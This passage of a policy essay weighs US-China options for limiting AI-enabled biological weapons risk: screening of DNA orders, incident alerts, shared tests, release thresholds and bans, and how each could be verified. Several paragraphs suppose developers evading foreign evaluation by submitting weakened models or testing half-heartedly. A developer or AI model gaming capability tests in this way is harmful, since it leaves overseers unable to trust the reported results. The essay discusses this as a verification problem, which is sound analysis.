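- Pursue mandatory screening of DNA orders and customers.
- Help experts write joint standards for overseeing dual-use research.
- Guard against mirror life.
- Train future biosecurity specialists together.

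Mirror life means organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in natural living things. Scientists have not made any, and some fear that immune systems would fail to recognise them. Yassif and Dai said such organisms should never be created, which is the closest the statement comes to a ban.

The screening request would change the most in practice, because neither country yet requires every supplier to screen. But each country would follow its own "domestic laws and practices", so a supplier could still face different rules in each. The statement concerns non-state actors and does not mention either government's own research, which is the hardest subject.

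A larger group met at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026 for the fifth International Dialogue on AI Safety. Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University started the series in 2023, and all four attended. The scientists and governance specialists at the meeting wrote and signed a joint statement, which appears in English and Chinese in Tsinghua AIR's *防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026).

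They asked states to recognise AI-enabled hacking and biological misuse as a common threat and to commit to preventing both, and said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to do so. They wanted governments to make synthesis screening comprehensive and mandatory as an immediate priority. They would limit the most dangerous biological capabilities and datasets to vetted users until wider defences are ready. They also asked developers of open-weight models to filter high-risk biological knowledge out of training data, but accepted that this would only slow its spread.

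The signatories made firmer proposals on hacking than on biology, probably because they regarded hacking as the more immediate danger. For hacking, they wanted governments and developers to set thresholds that would trigger testing and delayed release, backed by a "legal compact". For biology, they proposed levels of oversight like those for high-security laboratories, with early access for officials to the most worrying models. But an open-weight model with dangerous biological abilities would also be impossible to recall, so the argument for delaying release applies to both.

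The request that each leading country build its own capacity to test for biological uplift is well suited to rivals. Chinese officials would not have to send a model to Washington, or American officials to Beijing, but each government would learn more about the danger from its own companies.

More than 100 people met at Asilomar in California on 8 and 9 April to discuss how AI affects nuclear and biological weapons. In *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*, Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026) argue for a permanent group of AI developers and outside security experts to judge which new capabilities need limits. Developers often see a new capability first, but may not know whether it would matter in a real weapons programme.

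### A common interest, and reasons for suspicion

An epidemic started by terrorists would harm both the United States and China, wherever it began. Goldsmith argues that the risk from open-weight models gives the two countries an unusual reason to cooperate, because it does not belong to any single state. Goldsmith therefore thinks an American intelligence effort to monitor online groups for signs of biological misuse should not rule out sharing information with China.

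This interest is real, but each government also worries about the other. In *Trump-Xi Summit*, Nathan Paxton, who works on biological policy at NTI, explains how an American lead in AI could look like a weapons threat. He starts with the difficulty of reading a state's intentions. Biological weapons are unpredictable and slow, so it is not obvious why a state would want them, and outsiders can learn very little about its intentions from its dual-use tools. Those intentions depend on larger aims such as security, prestige or the survival of its government.

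Paxton then draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued that leaders act more on their reading of ambiguous signals than on the facts, that they tend to assume the worst, and that suspicion in one area spreads to others. American politicians and AI executives talk about keeping China from sharing in their AI advances. Some leading figures also put the chance that AI will end humanity at 10% to 25%. Chinese officials who hear both messages might see exclusion from the technology as a threat, whatever reassurances they receive.

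They might then revise their view of American intentions on biological weapons and expand their own defensive research. American officials could read that expansion as evidence of a Chinese weapons programme and respond in kind. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, in which each side's attempt to protect itself makes the other feel less safe.

Paxton is describing how Chinese leaders might think, not reporting that they have reached this conclusion. The theory also cannot predict how large a lead must be to cause alarm. But it fits biology better than it fits many other technologies, because defensive and weapons research can involve much the same questions. The London signatories recognised this problem when they asked governments to organise defensive research so that it would not also advance offensive capabilities.

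Managed access could make the suspicion worse, because Chinese officials will notice if nearly all the approved organisations are American or allied. The US order in June that stopped foreigners from using two Anthropic models was an even clearer sign of exclusion. Governments shouldn't abandon managed access for this reason, but they could let public-health scientists from rival countries apply for supervised use.

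### Lewis's argument against an agreement

In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (2026), written for the think tank CEPA in August, James Lewis considered calls for an agreement on AI and biological weapons "disconnected from reality". He argued that countries need to share a sense of danger, such as the fear of nuclear war that followed the Cuban Missile Crisis, and agree that the danger requires action. China and Russia seemed to him unwilling to discuss AI's risks seriously with the United States. He also thought China believed it could manage those risks without pausing development.

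Lewis also wants few participants, because each additional one makes agreement harder. The UN is too large to begin such talks, and companies should not take part as the equals of states. But an agreement without China would have limited value, and China might negotiate mainly to slow the United States down. Lewis writes that in earlier talks on conventional weapons, China proposed thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own.

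Limits are also hard to check. Brewery equipment can grow microbes for weapons, so past efforts to control biological weapons even considered restrictions on breweries. Remote evidence can also mislead. In 1998 the United States bombed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan after satellite images and soil samples seemed to show that it was involved in weapons production.

Lewis doubts that AI changes much, because biological weapons are easy to make but hard to use, and they may infect the attacker. AI could help design a more sophisticated weapon without removing these disadvantages. Lewis would therefore ask what is needed to supplement existing agreements such as the BWC.

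Much of this is persuasive if the aim is a treaty modeled on nuclear arms control, but Lewis's last point depends on who the attacker is. A government has to worry about infecting its own soldiers and citizens, while a small group that wants mass death may not care. Most novices in the Active Site trial failed even with AI's help, but if better models remove some of the difficulty, more people could become capable of an attack, even though the weapons remain unattractive to armies.

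Lewis also understates how often people have used such weapons, listing only attacks on a salad bar and a subway car. Japan used biological weapons in China during the Second World War, and letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001.

The summits are partial evidence against the claim that China will not talk. Less than a month after Lewis's article, the two governments announced the incident channel and a date for their dialogue. But they agreed on no limits, so Lewis's doubts about a formal agreement still stand.

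Talks can also be worthwhile without an agreement. The former American officials in Chow's article think the dialogue gives Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That may reassure sceptics there, though Chinese officials can presumably see this advantage too and may say less as a result.

Waiting for rival powers to develop a shared sense of danger is a poor plan if only a disaster would create it. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, argues for building several layers of defence before AI's ability to help make biological weapons becomes undeniable. Countries can build many of these defences without an agreement, but some, most clearly synthesis screening, would work better if both sides adopted them.

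Lewis is right that companies shouldn't negotiate as though they were governments. But companies have the models, the test results and the records of suspicious use, so officials who leave them out of the talks might agree on limits that nobody knows how to measure.

### Comparing four possible agreements

In general, the more an agreement restricts, the more each state has to reveal to prove that it is complying.

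| Agreement | What would the other side check? | What would a state have to reveal? | How might cheating go unnoticed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident alerts | Whether warnings are prompt and accurate | What happened, which model was involved and how officials found out | A government stays silent, or a company never tells it |
| Shared tests | Whether the same test gives similar results in both countries | Methods and scores, and perhaps some private questions | A developer tests a weaker version or hides its best model |
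| Common release thresholds | Whether a developer released a model above the limit without the agreed safeguards | Test results from before release and details of the safeguards | Half-hearted testing produces a low score |
| Binding ban on certain capabilities | Whether anyone is building or using them | Training data, computing records, laboratories and defence research | A small project passes for medical research |

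Incident alerts are the easiest to start because the governments have already agreed on a channel. If an American company blocked a user in China who seemed to be trying to make a virus more dangerous, a warning could help the Chinese police find that person before any laboratory work began. But it would also show how closely the company can watch its users. If the user worked for a secret government programme, the people running it would learn that someone had noticed them.

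American officials would therefore be tempted to hold back the cases that looked most like the work of a state. The channel could still be useful against criminals and terrorists, whom both governments want to stop. To make it work for biology, the two governments could agree on a short list of events to report, such as the theft of a model with dangerous biological abilities or a credible attempt to make a biological weapon. Companies would also need a legal duty to report these events to their own governments.

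Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, usefully compares AI risk to infectious disease. Countries report outbreaks because early warnings protect everyone, and this reporting doesn't require the weapons counts used in arms control. But governments have also hidden outbreaks, partly because they feared travel and trade bans. A country that reports an AI incident would likewise want some assurance that its rival would not use the report to justify new sanctions.

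Shared testing could begin with a model that both countries can already download. An American institute and a Chinese one would run the same harmless biology test on it and compare their scores. If the scores differed, the institutes could look for the reason without either country exposing a private model. Once their methods matched, each institute would test its own country's leading models and report the results. Bessent's planned exchange could lead to this kind of testing, and the working group run by NTI and Concordia AI already brings together evaluators from both countries.

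A developer could undermine foreign testing by submitting a version of its model that had lost some biological knowledge, or by leaving out a stronger model that only its own staff use. To rule this out, foreign testers would need access to the developer's computers, which companies resist giving even to each other. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI*, report that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in the year to stress-test each other's public models. If two American companies could not agree on testing models that anyone can use, rival governments are unlikely to exchange unreleased ones.

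A government that cheated on its reports would still have learned from the exchange how to test its own models properly. It would also have a reason to do so, since terrorists could misuse a dangerous Chinese model, for example, in China as easily as abroad. But testers should keep realistic attack scenarios out of the exchange.

Common release thresholds would revive the idea behind the Seoul plan, this time between the two countries that matter most. Open-weight models would be unusually easy to check because anyone can download and test them, whereas a secret weapons programme may stay hidden for decades. But copies of a published model would already be spreading by the time a rival tested it, so each government would have to check its own developers' models before release. The rival's tests would mainly confirm that it had done so.

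The two sides could still argue about a result. In a hypothetical case, they agree to restrict any model that enables at least 60% of novices to complete a harmless laboratory task. A developer runs a trial in which 22 of 40 novices, or 55%, succeed. With so few people, the plausible range for the true success rate is about 40% to 70%, so the model might be over the limit. The report also might not show whether the developer had chosen its sample to get a low result. A safety margin would help. For instance, the two sides could restrict any model whose plausible range reaches 60%.

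Negotiators would also favour thresholds that suited their own industry. A limit on open-weight releases would fall heavily on Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, while a limit set at the highest level of capability would affect American companies first. Lewis warned of the same problem with conventional weapons. It would be fairer to apply one capability limit to every model, with safeguards suited to how the developer releases it, though open-weight developers would still find it harder to comply.

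Someone would have to settle such disputes. About 400 researchers called in October for an international body to enforce AI safety standards (*Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards*, 2026). It would be easier to create a small technical panel that both governments trusted to repeat disputed tests than a body with enforcement powers.

A binding ban would be by far the hardest to check. Governments could, for example, forbid anyone to use AI to design pathogens more dangerous than those in nature. Inspectors would need to know what data a laboratory had used, what its computers had run and which designs its scientists had made. They would also have to inspect military research, which the BWC gives members no right to do even for physical weapons.

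Large data centres are hard to hide, but many biological models need only modest computing power. A government could train one at an ordinary university, describe it as a vaccine project and delete the worrying designs before inspectors arrive. The inspectors might then find only the files they would expect in an honest laboratory. Intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and DNA order records could provide clues, though a state with its own synthesis machines would not need to order DNA from an outside supplier.

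A ban that nobody can fully verify may still be worth having, as the Biological Weapons Convention has been, because it gives governments a reason to pass national laws and discourages open violations. Such a ban would be easier to apply to a physical product than to knowledge inside an AI model. Mirror life is a good candidate, since Chinese and American experts already agree that nobody should make it and no country would have to give up an existing weapon. Inspectors could miss the early computer work, but a state would eventually have to build the organism in a laboratory.
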